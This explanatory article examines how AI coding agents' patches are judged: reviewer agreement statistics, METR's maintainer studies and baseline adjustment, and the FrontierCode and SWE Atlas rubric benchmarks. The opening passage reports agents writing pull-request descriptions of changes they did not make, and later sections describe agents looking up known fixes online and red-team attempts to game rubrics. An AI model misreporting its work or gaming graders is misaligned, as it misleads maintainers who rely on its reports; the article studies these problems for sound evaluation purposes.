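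A description that doesn't match the code is a bigger problem. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch in 406 of 23,247 agent pull requests (1.7%). The most common kind was a description of changes the agent had not made. Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others.

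Much of that difference is due to Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Some of these may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and work-in-progress markers. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. That 20-point gap is still considerable, but it doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections, because an agent that misreports its work may also have done it badly.

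Whether to show the description depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Maintainers see one in practice, so a study of what they would merge should include it, even though an agent's writing style may reveal the source. A study of code quality is better without it, because a confident summary could lead reviewers to miss a fault, and a clumsy one could make them rate good code lower. An evaluator interested in both can collect a first verdict on the code alone, then show the description, let the reviewer change the verdict, and count the changes to measure how much the description matters.

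## Measuring disagreement between reviewers and correcting for it

If two reviewers judge the same 100 patches and give the same verdict on 85 of them, their raw agreement is 85%. Raw agreement can be high even if neither reviewer reads the code, because two reviewers who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two reviewers, allows for this by comparing the raw agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

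κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if both reviewers kept their own acceptance rates but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare tables that have the same raw agreement but very different kappas. Applied to patches, one of them looks like this:

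| | B rejects | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rejects** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **A accepts** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Reviewer A rejects 90% of the patches and reviewer B rejects 85%. By chance, they would both reject 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% and both accept 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so chance agreement is 78%. Their observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32.

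In another table from the same source, both reviewers reject 40 patches, both accept 45, and they disagree on 15. Raw agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.70.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some attribute it to a flaw in the statistic. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox tends to appear when one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, and Gwet's AC1 is then more suitable. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.81 for the table above. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the customary verbal labels for kappa values, such as "substantial", to AC1.

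The low kappa is useful for patch review because readers want to know which patches are mergeable, and these two reviewers hardly agree on that. Of the 20 patches that at least one reviewer accepted, both accepted only five.

An older proposal by Cicchetti and Feinstein, which Shankar and Bangdiwala describe, makes this visible by reporting agreement separately for each verdict. Agreement on rejections is twice the number of joint rejections divided by the two reviewers' combined rejections, which gives 160 / 175, or 91%. Agreement on acceptances, calculated the same way, is 10 / 25, or 40%. These two percentages are easier to interpret than kappa or AC1 alone.

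If both reviewers reject every patch, as they might have done with the 15 patches in METR's 2025 study, kappa is undefined. Observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. To measure agreement, an evaluator has to include some patches that reviewers are likely to accept.

### More than two reviewers

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, and not every reviewer has to mark every patch. It compares disagreement instead of agreement:

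α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the table above, the reviewers disagreed on 15% of the patches. The expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random, without replacement, from all 200 (175 rejections and 25 acceptances) would differ, which is 22% (2 × 175 × 25 / (200 × 199)). Alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.22, or about 0.32, almost the same as kappa.

Alpha can also account for how far apart two marks are, so that on a scale of letter grades, an A and a B count as a smaller disagreement than an A and an F. By convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. The right minimum depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

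Calculating kappa or alpha requires patches that at least two people have graded. METR's 2026 study gave each patch to one maintainer, so its reviews cannot be used to calculate either statistic.

### How consistently people judge code

Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on code directly in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* They recruited 28 students at King's College London, from third-year undergraduates to doctoral students, all proficient in Java. The graders worked in seven groups of four, and each group marked the same 40 first-year assignments. They gave each assignment four letter grades, from F to A++, using the course's own rubric.

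| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Average change when regrading the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1.79 grade steps |
| Code elegance | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| Readability | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Documentation | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.57 |

AC2 is the version of AC1 for ordered scales. It is much higher than alpha here, partly because only about 10% of the grades were below B−. When most grades are high, graders can give fairly similar grades without being able to tell a good assignment from a better one, and alpha penalises that. An evaluator comparing two agents of similar quality needs reviewers who can make this distinction, so alpha is more relevant.

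The grades also show that the disagreement was real. Even for grades of A− and above, the four graders came within three steps of each other on fewer than 20% of the assignments. They agreed most on failures, such as programs that did not compile, and least on the middle of the scale.

The last column of the table comes from one assignment that Messer and colleagues repeated unannounced in each grader's second batch. Of the 22 graders who did not notice the repeat, only one gave the same four grades again. Yet 24 of all 28 graders said afterwards that they had graded consistently. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence of consistency.

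Correctness has the highest alpha but also the largest change on regrading. Messer and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers have settled preferences about elegance, readability and documentation, which would explain why they repeat their own judgements on these criteria fairly well but disagree with each other. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because each grader had only one repeated assignment.

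Maintainers probably agree with each other more than these students did. Twenty-one of the 28 students had never graded before, and they had no training in applying the rubric. The assignment was a predator-prey simulation with many acceptable designs, whereas the golden patches in METR's 2026 study change about 17 lines on average. A choice between accepting and rejecting also leaves less room for disagreement than a scale of more than a dozen grades. In Kwa and colleagues' small comparison, maintainers' scores correlated at about 0.9.

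The problem with the rubric's wording is more likely to occur in other rubrics. Code lost marks for being "unnecessarily complex" or "overly commented", and a program got a C if it worked on "the majority" of inputs. METR's 2025 criterion for verbose or brittle code leaves just as much to reviewers' judgment. Graders disagreed this much even with a rubric that a university had used for years, so an evaluator can't assume that written criteria are enough to make reviewers agree.

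### Expert agreement in GDPval

Professional experience does not remove disagreement either. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts in 44 occupations compare an AI model's work in their field with a human professional's, without being told which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that these experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, although a comparison took them over an hour on average.

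The 71% includes partial agreement. A grader's verdict H is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one grader prefers the model's output and the other calls a tie, the pair scores half a point for agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues do not correct for chance agreement, arguing that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable because the scores are ordered. However, alpha has a version for ordered scores, which Messer and colleagues used.

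Two graders who give verdicts at random in the same proportions would agree at least 50% of the time under this formula. The unrounded agreement rate is 70.8%, so a rough upper limit on agreement beyond chance is (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42. Agreement beyond chance would be lower if one verdict were much more common than the others.

This number is weak evidence about code review in particular, because the graders also included nurses, lawyers and estate agents. Choosing the better of two pieces of work is also a different task from deciding whether one is good enough. Graders may disagree about which of two equally good pieces is better, even if they would all accept both.

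The experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. Patch reviewers will probably also agree more about an agent that writes very poor code than about one that comes close to the standard. An evaluator should therefore measure agreement again for each new generation of agents instead of reusing an old figure.

### Why two reviewers disagree

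Two reviewers may disagree because a criterion is unclear, because one of them missed a defect, or because their tastes differ. To find out which, an evaluator can show each reviewer the other's reasons and ask whether they want to change their verdict.

| Cause | What happens when the reviewers compare reasons | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear criterion | They agree about what the code does but not about what the criterion requires | Rewrite the criterion and add an example |
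| Missed defect | One of them had not seen the problem and now agrees that it exists | More review time, or a second reviewer |
| Difference of taste | They agree about the code and the criterion, and still weigh the fault differently | None; report the disagreement |

The Django patch from the beginning could produce all of these disagreements. One reviewer might miss a defect because they did not think of numeric passwords. Two others might think of them but disagree about whether the issue covers them, because the criterion for correct behaviour does not settle it. Another two might agree that the omission is a fault, but one would merge the patch and fix it later, while the other would send it back.

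Written comments alone are often not enough to tell why reviewers disagree. In Messer and colleagues' study, four graders gave one program's elegance a C, B−, A− and A++. The grader who gave the C criticised repeated code, while the one who gave the A− praised a solid implementation. The latter may have missed the repetition or may not have minded it.

Another program opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Two graders gave it a D and a C− for correctness, while the others, who put more weight on the extra features, gave it a B+ and an A+. The rubric had no rule for how much a harmless but visible fault should count.

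Before looking for these causes, an evaluator should check that the reviewers judged the same code in the same setup. One program in the study got an A+, an A and two Fs for correctness, and both graders who gave it an F did so because it would not compile. Messer and colleagues had accidentally added extra files when they removed the students' names. They told the graders to delete these files and mark the program again, but some may not have done so.

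The cause of a disagreement also determines how to combine the verdicts. A majority vote is reasonable for matters of taste, but it works badly when some reviewers have missed a defect. If each of three reviewers independently has a 60% chance of finding a serious bug, at least two of them find it 65% of the time, so a majority vote lets the patch through the other 35%. At least one finds it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). A bug that one reviewer can demonstrate should therefore count regardless of how the other two voted.

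### METR's golden baseline

METR could not measure agreement between its maintainers in 2026, but it could compare their decisions with their projects' earlier ones. It mixed in 47 golden patches, a random half of the available patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers were not told about the earlier merges, and they accepted 32 of the 47 (68%).

The maintainers rated 40 of the golden patches, or about 85%, as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. That is eight more than they accepted, so about half of the 15 rejected patches seem to have been nearly ready. METR concludes that the last part of the decision is somewhat subjective.

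The other seven patches are harder to explain by differences in taste. The maintainers may have noticed real defects that the original reviewers missed, or the project's standards may have risen since. The maintainers may also have lacked context, because the issues were old and they had no automatic checks to rely on.

To allow for this strictness, METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by the golden baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate is

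34% / 68% = 50%

METR treats the test scores in the same way, but every golden patch passes the tests, so it divides them by 100% and they stay the same. The adjustment therefore raises the maintainers' figures and narrows the gap between the two methods:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

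The percentages follow from the two gaps METR published. If M is the unadjusted acceptance rate, M/0.68 − M must equal the 10.7-point difference, so M is about 23%.

The adjustment also weakens METR's evidence that agents progress more slowly when judged by maintainers than by tests. Before the adjustment, scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 15.5 percentage points a year more slowly than scores based on tests, a clearly significant difference (standard error 4.6). The difference falls to 9.6 points and is no longer significant once the adjustment is applied. Dividing by 0.68 adds more points to a high acceptance rate than to a low one, so it raises the newer models' scores most.

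METR's alternative cutoff of 80% progress has a similar effect, narrowing the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About a third of that gap therefore comes from patches that the maintainers considered nearly ready.

### What dividing by the baseline assumes

An adjusted rate of 50% can mean two things. The first is that maintainers accept the agent's patches half as often as they accept golden patches. This reading needs no further assumptions, and METR uses it to label its charts, on which 100% stands for the performance of golden patches.

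Readers may also take it to mean that half of the agent's patches are truly mergeable. That requires an assumption about bad patches, which a formula from medicine makes clear. Researchers use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026). For patches, let p be the share that is truly mergeable, a the share of good patches that reviewers accept, and f the share of bad patches that they accept by mistake. The acceptance rate is then

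observed = a × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (observed − f) / (a − f)

In medical terms, a is the sensitivity of the test and 1 − f is its specificity. If f is zero, this becomes METR's division, so METR's adjustment estimates the mergeable share only if maintainers never accept a bad patch.

If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, an observed acceptance rate of 34% implies that (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the patches are good, instead of 50%. Out of 100 patches, the maintainers would accept about 28 of the 41 good ones and six of the 59 bad ones, for a total of 34.

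For METR's own results, the correction would be smaller. Its main analysis leaves out the 31 reviewed patches that had failed the tests and counts every failing patch as rejected, so only passing patches can be wrongly accepted. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing patches. If f is 10%, about 51% of the passing patches would be truly mergeable, compared with 58% by METR's division. Across all patches, the adjusted rate would fall from 33% to 29%, and the gap between tests and maintainers would grow from 24 to about 28 points.

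Nobody knows f, because METR's golden patches show only how maintainers treat patches that someone once accepted. An evaluator could estimate f by adding human pull requests that the project had rejected for a specific fault. Other rejections would not help, since Peralta and colleagues found that many have nothing to do with the code. Alternatively, the evaluator could insert serious bugs into good patches and count how many the maintainers accept.

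The estimate of a can also be wrong. Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates measured in one sample must also hold in the main study. Golden patches may have gone through several rounds of revision, so they could be better than an agent patch that is only just good enough. If maintainers reject borderline patches more often, a is lower for agent patches than for golden patches, and METR's adjustment is too small.

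On the other hand, some golden patches may no longer deserve acceptance. If a tenth of them fall short of today's standards and the maintainers correctly reject all of these, the maintainers accept 68 of every 90 good patches, or 76%. Correcting for that acceptance rate raises an observed rate of 34% to 45%.

### How uncertain the baseline is

A baseline of 68% from 47 patches is imprecise. Its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47), or 6.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. Correcting an observed rate of 34% with baselines in this interval gives anything from 42% to 62%.

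Edwards and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible error rates when there is no good information about them. For an agent with an observed rate of 34%, the estimated share of mergeable patches would be:

| Bad patches accepted | Baseline 55% | Baseline 68% | Baseline 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 50% | 42% |
| 5% | 58% | 46% | 38% |
| 10% | 53% | 41% | 34% |

METR is not unusual in treating the 68% as exact: according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, most of the interval methods it considers for the Rogan–Gladen estimate take the error rates as known. The variance formula in Edwards and colleagues' tutorial includes the missing uncertainty. If f is zero, the extra term for a baseline from m golden patches is

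a(1 − a)p² / (m × a²)

With a = 0.68, p = 0.33 and m = 47, this is about 0.0011, or a standard error of 3.3 points. Combining it with METR's 2.7 points gives a standard error of about 4.3 points for the gap (√(2.7² + 3.3²)). The 95% interval for the 24.2-point gap then widens from 19 to 29 points to about 16 to 33 points, which is still well above zero.

METR could also have included this uncertainty without extra reviews by resampling the golden patches along with the agents' patches in the bootstrap it already used for its intervals. Reviewing all 95 golden patches instead of half would have narrowed the baseline's interval from about 13 points either side to about 9. Narrowing it to 5 points would take over 330 patches, far more than these three projects have in the benchmark.

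An estimate of f needs a reasonably large sample too. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the validation study had only 32 people without HIV, too few to measure the test's false positive rate precisely.

### Three projects and four people

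METR also calculated the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers for each project:

| Project | Maintainers | Gap (standard error) | Difference in yearly progress (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points (4.6) | −12.1 points (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points (4.1) | 21.4 points (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points (5.2) | 23.7 points (10.5) |

A positive number in the last column means that scores based on maintainers' decisions rose more slowly than scores based on tests. The scikit-learn estimate is negative but too noisy to interpret.

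Tests overstate the agents' success in all three projects, which makes METR's main result more convincing. The gap is about 25 points larger for pytest than for scikit-learn, a difference of more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the data can't show what causes the difference, because only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches. Pytest may have higher standards than the other projects, agents may write worse code for it, or that maintainer may be unusually strict. Sphinx has the same problem.

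A separate baseline for each project would help, because a strict maintainer would reject more golden patches too. If METR used the pooled 68% for every project, the 43 points may still include some of the pytest maintainer's strictness. However, there are only 47 golden patches, or about 16 per project, and a baseline of 68% from 16 patches has a margin of error of about 23 points.

Scikit-learn is the only project where METR could have compared reviewers. METR split the patches between the two maintainers at random, so a large difference in their acceptance rates would probably reflect the maintainers rather than the patches. However, METR reports only their combined results.

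### Remedies and what they cost

These are rough costs for a study with 300 patches and four reviewers, assuming that two reviewers disagree on 15% of patches:

| Remedy | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Calibration round in which all four mark the same ten patches | 40 reviews and a discussion |
| Second rating for 60 patches | 60 reviews |
| Adjudication of the disagreements among those 60 | about 9 reviews |
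| 50 deliberately faulty patches | 50 reviews, and the time to make the patches |
| Separate reporting of contested patches | none beyond the second ratings |

In a **calibration round**, reviewers mark a few patches independently, compare their reasons and agree on how to read the criteria. This mainly fixes unclear wording. Messer and colleagues describe an engineering course in which tutors first graded two benchmark assignments, which reduced the variation between tutors. They also cite a review of 75 studies, which found that rubrics can make grading more reliable if they are specific to the task and come with examples or training. But a later study of schoolteachers found that grading each criterion separately improved agreement only slightly, so evaluators should not expect large gains. Patches from the calibration round should not count towards the results, because the reviewers have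 discussed them.

Calibration can also remove disagreement that the evaluator wants to measure. If the goal is to learn what maintainers would merge in practice, their differences in taste are part of the answer, and training them to agree would make the results less realistic. Calibration discussions should then cover only what the criteria mean, and each maintainer should decide how serious a fault is.

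Having two reviewers rate the same random subset of patches makes it possible to calculate agreement. If they agree on 85% of 60 patches, the 95% interval for raw agreement is about ±9 points. Kappa is much less precise when most verdicts are the same. If the 60 patches follow the pattern of the first table, kappa is 0.32 with an interval of roughly ±0.4, which is consistent with anything from no agreement beyond chance to quite good agreement. In that case, it is better to report agreement on acceptances and rejections separately, with the counts.

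The second reviewer should know the project as well as the first, or the comparison will measure differences in expertise instead of consistency. If a project has only one willing maintainer, an evaluator can ask that person to review some patches again a few weeks later. This shows how stable the maintainer's verdicts are, but not whether colleagues would share them. The evaluator should afterwards ask whether the maintainer recognised any of the patches, because six of the 28 graders in Messer and colleagues' study recognised their repeated assignment.

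In **adjudication**, a third reviewer settles each disagreement. This takes little work for a subset of patches, but covering all 300 would more than double the work, because it would require 300 second ratings and about 45 third ones. The adjudicator should check any alleged defect by running the code rather than just casting a third vote. The evaluator should also publish the original verdicts, because a table of final decisions makes the reviewers look unanimous.

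**Reporting contested patches separately** leaves matters of taste unresolved and shows readers how much the result depends on them. In the first table, both reviewers accept 5% of the patches, both reject 80%, and 15% are contested. A single acceptance rate, averaged across the two reviewers, would be 12.5%. An agent with 12% of its patches accepted by both reviewers and 1% contested would have the same average, but a project could rely on that agent much more.

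## Having machines apply a rubric that experts wrote

Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches for METR's 2026 study. FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition launched in June 2026, has each model attempt 150 tasks five times, so it needs at least 750 verdicts per model. It needs another 750 for each additional reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks. Maintainers could not read that many patches, so more than 20 of them wrote down what a patch must do for each task in the projects they maintain. Programs and LLM judges then apply these requirements to the agents' work. Writing the requirements takes over 40 hours per task but only has to be done once.

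### Six axes and a check for each

Lu and colleagues divide mergeability into six axes. These resemble METR's five criteria from 2025, but they add axes for scope and for damage to existing code, and they have no separate axis for documentation.

| Axis | How FrontierCode checks it | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | A program adds hidden tests to the repository and runs them. On complex tasks, a language model adapts them first. | all the tests pass |
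| No damage to existing code | A program runs a command, such as the existing test suite. | the command reports no error |
| Build, linting and style | A program runs the project's own commands. | the commands report no error |
| Tests | A program runs the agent's tests on the unfixed code. | the tests fail |
| Scope | A program compares the changed files and lines with set limits. An LLM judge can also check where the changes are. | the changes stay within the limits |
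| Code quality | An LLM judge reads the changes and a written instruction. | the judge's score reaches a threshold |

The agent receives a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on tests, linting and style. Because the guidelines cover tests, a missing test is clearly the agent's fault. Fault was less clear in METR's 2025 review because the instructions did not ask for tests in the project's own format.

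The check on the agent's tests automates what Qi and colleagues did for 28 merged patches. Like any check of this kind, it is of little use for new functions. A test with a typo also fails on the unfixed code, so the grader has to run the tests on the patched code too. Lu and colleagues don't mention this step.

The limits on **scope** differ from task to task. The author can list files that the patch may change, must not change or must delete. The author can also limit the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines and the number of files. An LLM judge can check other limits, such as whether the changes stay within one function. Setting limits for each task is better than using the same line limit for every task, because the author knows roughly how much code a good solution needs. But a correct fix can still fail if it belongs in a file that the author did not expect.

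OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified required a function name that the issue never mentioned. Cognition's tool, mutagent, addresses this fault in the tests for correct behaviour by having a language model change such details in the test or the application code so that the two match. A program then runs the test as usual.

Even if the test run is deterministic, the model still has to decide which differences are superficial. In the Django date task, a model that adapted the `0-0-0` test too loosely might accept a patch that returned a completely different date.

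Lu and colleagues prefer to check criteria with programs where possible, and use an LLM judge for softer qualities such as readability. Each task's author decides which criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

### The `LOG_WARNING` task

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project whose maintainer wants all warnings to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function should add the prefix `warning:` and always print to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. The agent has to write the function and use it in each of the many places where the code prints a warning.

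Some warnings are several lines long. The rubric requires the whole message to go through the new function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only, and sent the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
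```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so testing the output can't distinguish them. But if the project later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first version would write the whole warning to the file, while the second would write only the first line there and still print the rest on the screen.

The criterion is a blocker, so Opus's patch scores zero. The fault is real, but a maintainer could fix it in a few minutes by joining the lines, and might prefer that to rejecting the patch. A score based on time to fix would rate the patch as nearly finished. It is also debatable whether the agent disobeyed the instructions, which called for the function in every instance of a warning message. Someone could take that to mean only the line with the prefix.

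Lu and colleagues list style and readability as typical non-blockers, but this rubric's author made a question about good C++ style a blocker. That is the author's decision to make, since maintainers differ in what they would refuse to merge. However, each task has only one rubric, so we can't tell from the results how another maintainer of the same project would have scored the patch.

### Trying to break a rubric before using it

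Before a rubric goes into the benchmark, its author has to justify every criterion in writing and then attack the rubric from two sides.

First, the author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete patch. For the Django password issue, a patch that always puts `secret` in the environment variable would pass the original test, which uses `secret` as the password. The author could prevent this by testing several passwords, preferably including a numeric one.

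Next, the author writes a correct patch that differs from the reference solution. For example, the reference solution converts the password to text with `str(passwd)`, but `f'{passwd}'` does the same. If this patch fails, the rubric is too rigid. Cognition also has its coding agent, Devin, look for ways to cheat, which may turn up tricks a maintainer would not think of.

The author then writes four solutions intended to score at various points between 0% and 100%. This checks whether the rubric can distinguish an adequate patch from a good one when both work and deserve to pass. Because failing a blocker means a score of zero, the solutions with intermediate scores must pass every blocker and fail only some of the lesser criteria.

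Finally, an experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review each task. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Most tasks go through several rounds of changes.

This process is far more thorough than the usual practice of taking tests from an old pull request, but it still depends on which mistakes the attackers can imagine. An author who knows the project well may find it hard to think of the mistakes that an agent unfamiliar with it would make.

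### The 81% claim

The launch post gives the result in two ways. Its introduction says that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, while a later section says that it has 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. These claims are not equivalent, because the post defines misclassifications as both wrong solutions that a grader accepts and correct solutions that it rejects.

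If a benchmark accepted ten wrong patches and rejected ten correct ones, reducing only the false positives by 81% would leave about 12 of the 20 errors, while reducing all misclassifications by 81% would leave about four. Lu and colleagues base the 81% figure on an analysis of agents' runs, but they do not say in the text who decided which verdicts were correct or how many runs they examined.

The comparison is also with a weak benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. According to Scale Labs, SWE-Bench Pro counts a task as resolved if the patch passes both the new tests and the existing ones. A month after FrontierCode's launch, OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken. FrontierCode could therefore have far fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro and still have a fair number.

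Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells Devin and trains its own models for software engineering. It lets other companies have their models evaluated but doesn't plan to publish the tasks, because agents could then learn the answers. That precaution is sensible, but it also means that outsiders can't inspect the rubrics. OpenAI and Scale AI found hundreds of faults in SWE-Bench Pro partly because its tasks were public.

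### Internet access and stricter criteria

At the launch of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If the same reasoning effort worked best on each set, these averages imply about 87% on the easiest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50.

The hardest tasks are especially suspect. If Cognition chose them because agents kept failing them, it would also have tended to choose tasks with unfair criteria. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it found many faulty tasks among those its model often failed.

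Version 1.1 added a rule about internet use. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark allows legitimate use but gives a score of zero to any run flagged for looking up sources that contain the solution. Tasks from public projects need such a rule. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, points out in a blog post that an agent with open internet access may find the known fix instead of solving the bug.

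In 2025, METR excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution. Scoring those runs as zero keeps every task in the average, but it counts them as failures even if the agent could have solved the task honestly. Neither approach measures what the agent would have done without the solution, and both depend on detecting that the agent found it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published at the end of October, introduces a harder version. The tasks come from 55% more repositories and now include security fixes and performance improvements. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Each model's score is from its best reasoning effort:

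| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version separates these models better, with scores that span 28 points instead of 11. SWE-2, which seems to be Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth, so there is no sign that the company designed the new version to favour it.

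Part of the drop in scores probably comes from the 43% rise in the number of blockers. If an agent passes each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes every blocker on 70% of tasks with seven blockers and 60% of tasks with ten. The tasks also became larger, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the task description doesn't state but that an agent should be able to infer from the codebase. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. The type alias patch in METR's 2025 review might have failed such a criterion because it ignored the strategies that users can register.

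These criteria bring the benchmark closer to real review but are also the easiest to make unfair. Whether a requirement is a reasonable inference or a hidden demand depends on the person who writes it. Aggarwal and Hu found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that went beyond the issue, and a rubric can do the same. It helps somewhat if the rubric's writer tries to write a different correct solution, though the writer already knows the unstated requirement.

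Cognition also audited its reference solutions more closely. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the pull request the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Not all of these changes correct mistakes, since some tasks combine several pull requests or require something different. But the audits often found overlooked edge cases in merged code, and an agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. These findings make it more plausible that some of the golden patches METR's maintainers rejected in 2026 had real defects.

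### Replacing the code to test the tests

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Scale AI that also combines programs with expert-written rubrics. The agent has to write tests for existing code in 90 of the 284 tasks, refactor code in 70, and answer questions about a codebase in the other 124.

The grader checks the 90 test-writing tasks by mutation, which means breaking the code on purpose. FrontierCode's check on tests would not work for these tasks because the code under test already works and there is no unfixed version. The grader first runs the agent's tests on the working code, where they must pass. It then replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing and runs the tests again, when they must fail.

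A stub is a very crude fault. For `sliceGraphemeClusters`, a single test that checks that `hello` becomes `hel` would catch it. That test uses negative numbers. If it used positive ones, it would still catch the stub but would miss a fault in how the function handles negative numbers.

SWE Atlas uses an LLM judge with a rubric. Its test-writing tasks have about 17 criteria each on average. Criteria on how completely the tests cover the behaviour are mandatory, and a patch that misses any mandatory criterion fails the task. Criteria on where the tests are placed and whether they follow the project's conventions don't affect the score, though FrontierCode would give partial credit for them.

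For refactoring, the project's tests must still pass and the agent must not change any test files. The mandatory criteria require the agent to reach the goal of the refactoring, remove the old code and avoid certain bad practices. Updating the documentation is optional.

In Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison, every model would pass 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks if only the tests counted. The share that meets the rubric's mandatory criteria is about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, because agents often leave the structural work unfinished. For example, an agent may create the shared function that the task asks for but leave the old copies in place. The program then behaves as before, so the tests pass.

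In test writing, the gap is only about 10 to 15 points. Mutation is the stronger check because an agent has to write useful tests to pass it. The code in a refactoring task passes the existing tests before the agent begins.

GPT-5.4 in Codex was the best combination of model and agent software, passing 43.5% of all SWE Atlas tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 41.9%. The 95% intervals extend about 3.3 points either side, so the benchmark can't show which of the two is better. Both succeeded in all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks.

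Three experts independently audited each task before use, and Scale AI removed any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. This is a useful addition to FrontierCode's process because it gives people other than the author a vote on individual criteria. But a criterion that only one expert objected to stays in, and can still fail a patch if it is mandatory.

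### Rubrics written by a model

Expert-written rubrics are impractical for a company that wants to evaluate agents on thousands of issues in its own code. A language model can write the rubrics instead, but its criteria tend to be too vague if it sees only the issue. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the repository before writing the rubric.

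For one issue, a model without access to the code wrote a criterion requiring the patch to modify the file that implements the keyboard role. With access, it wrote a criterion that named the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`. The second criterion is easier for a judge to check, but it also excludes a fix made elsewhere.

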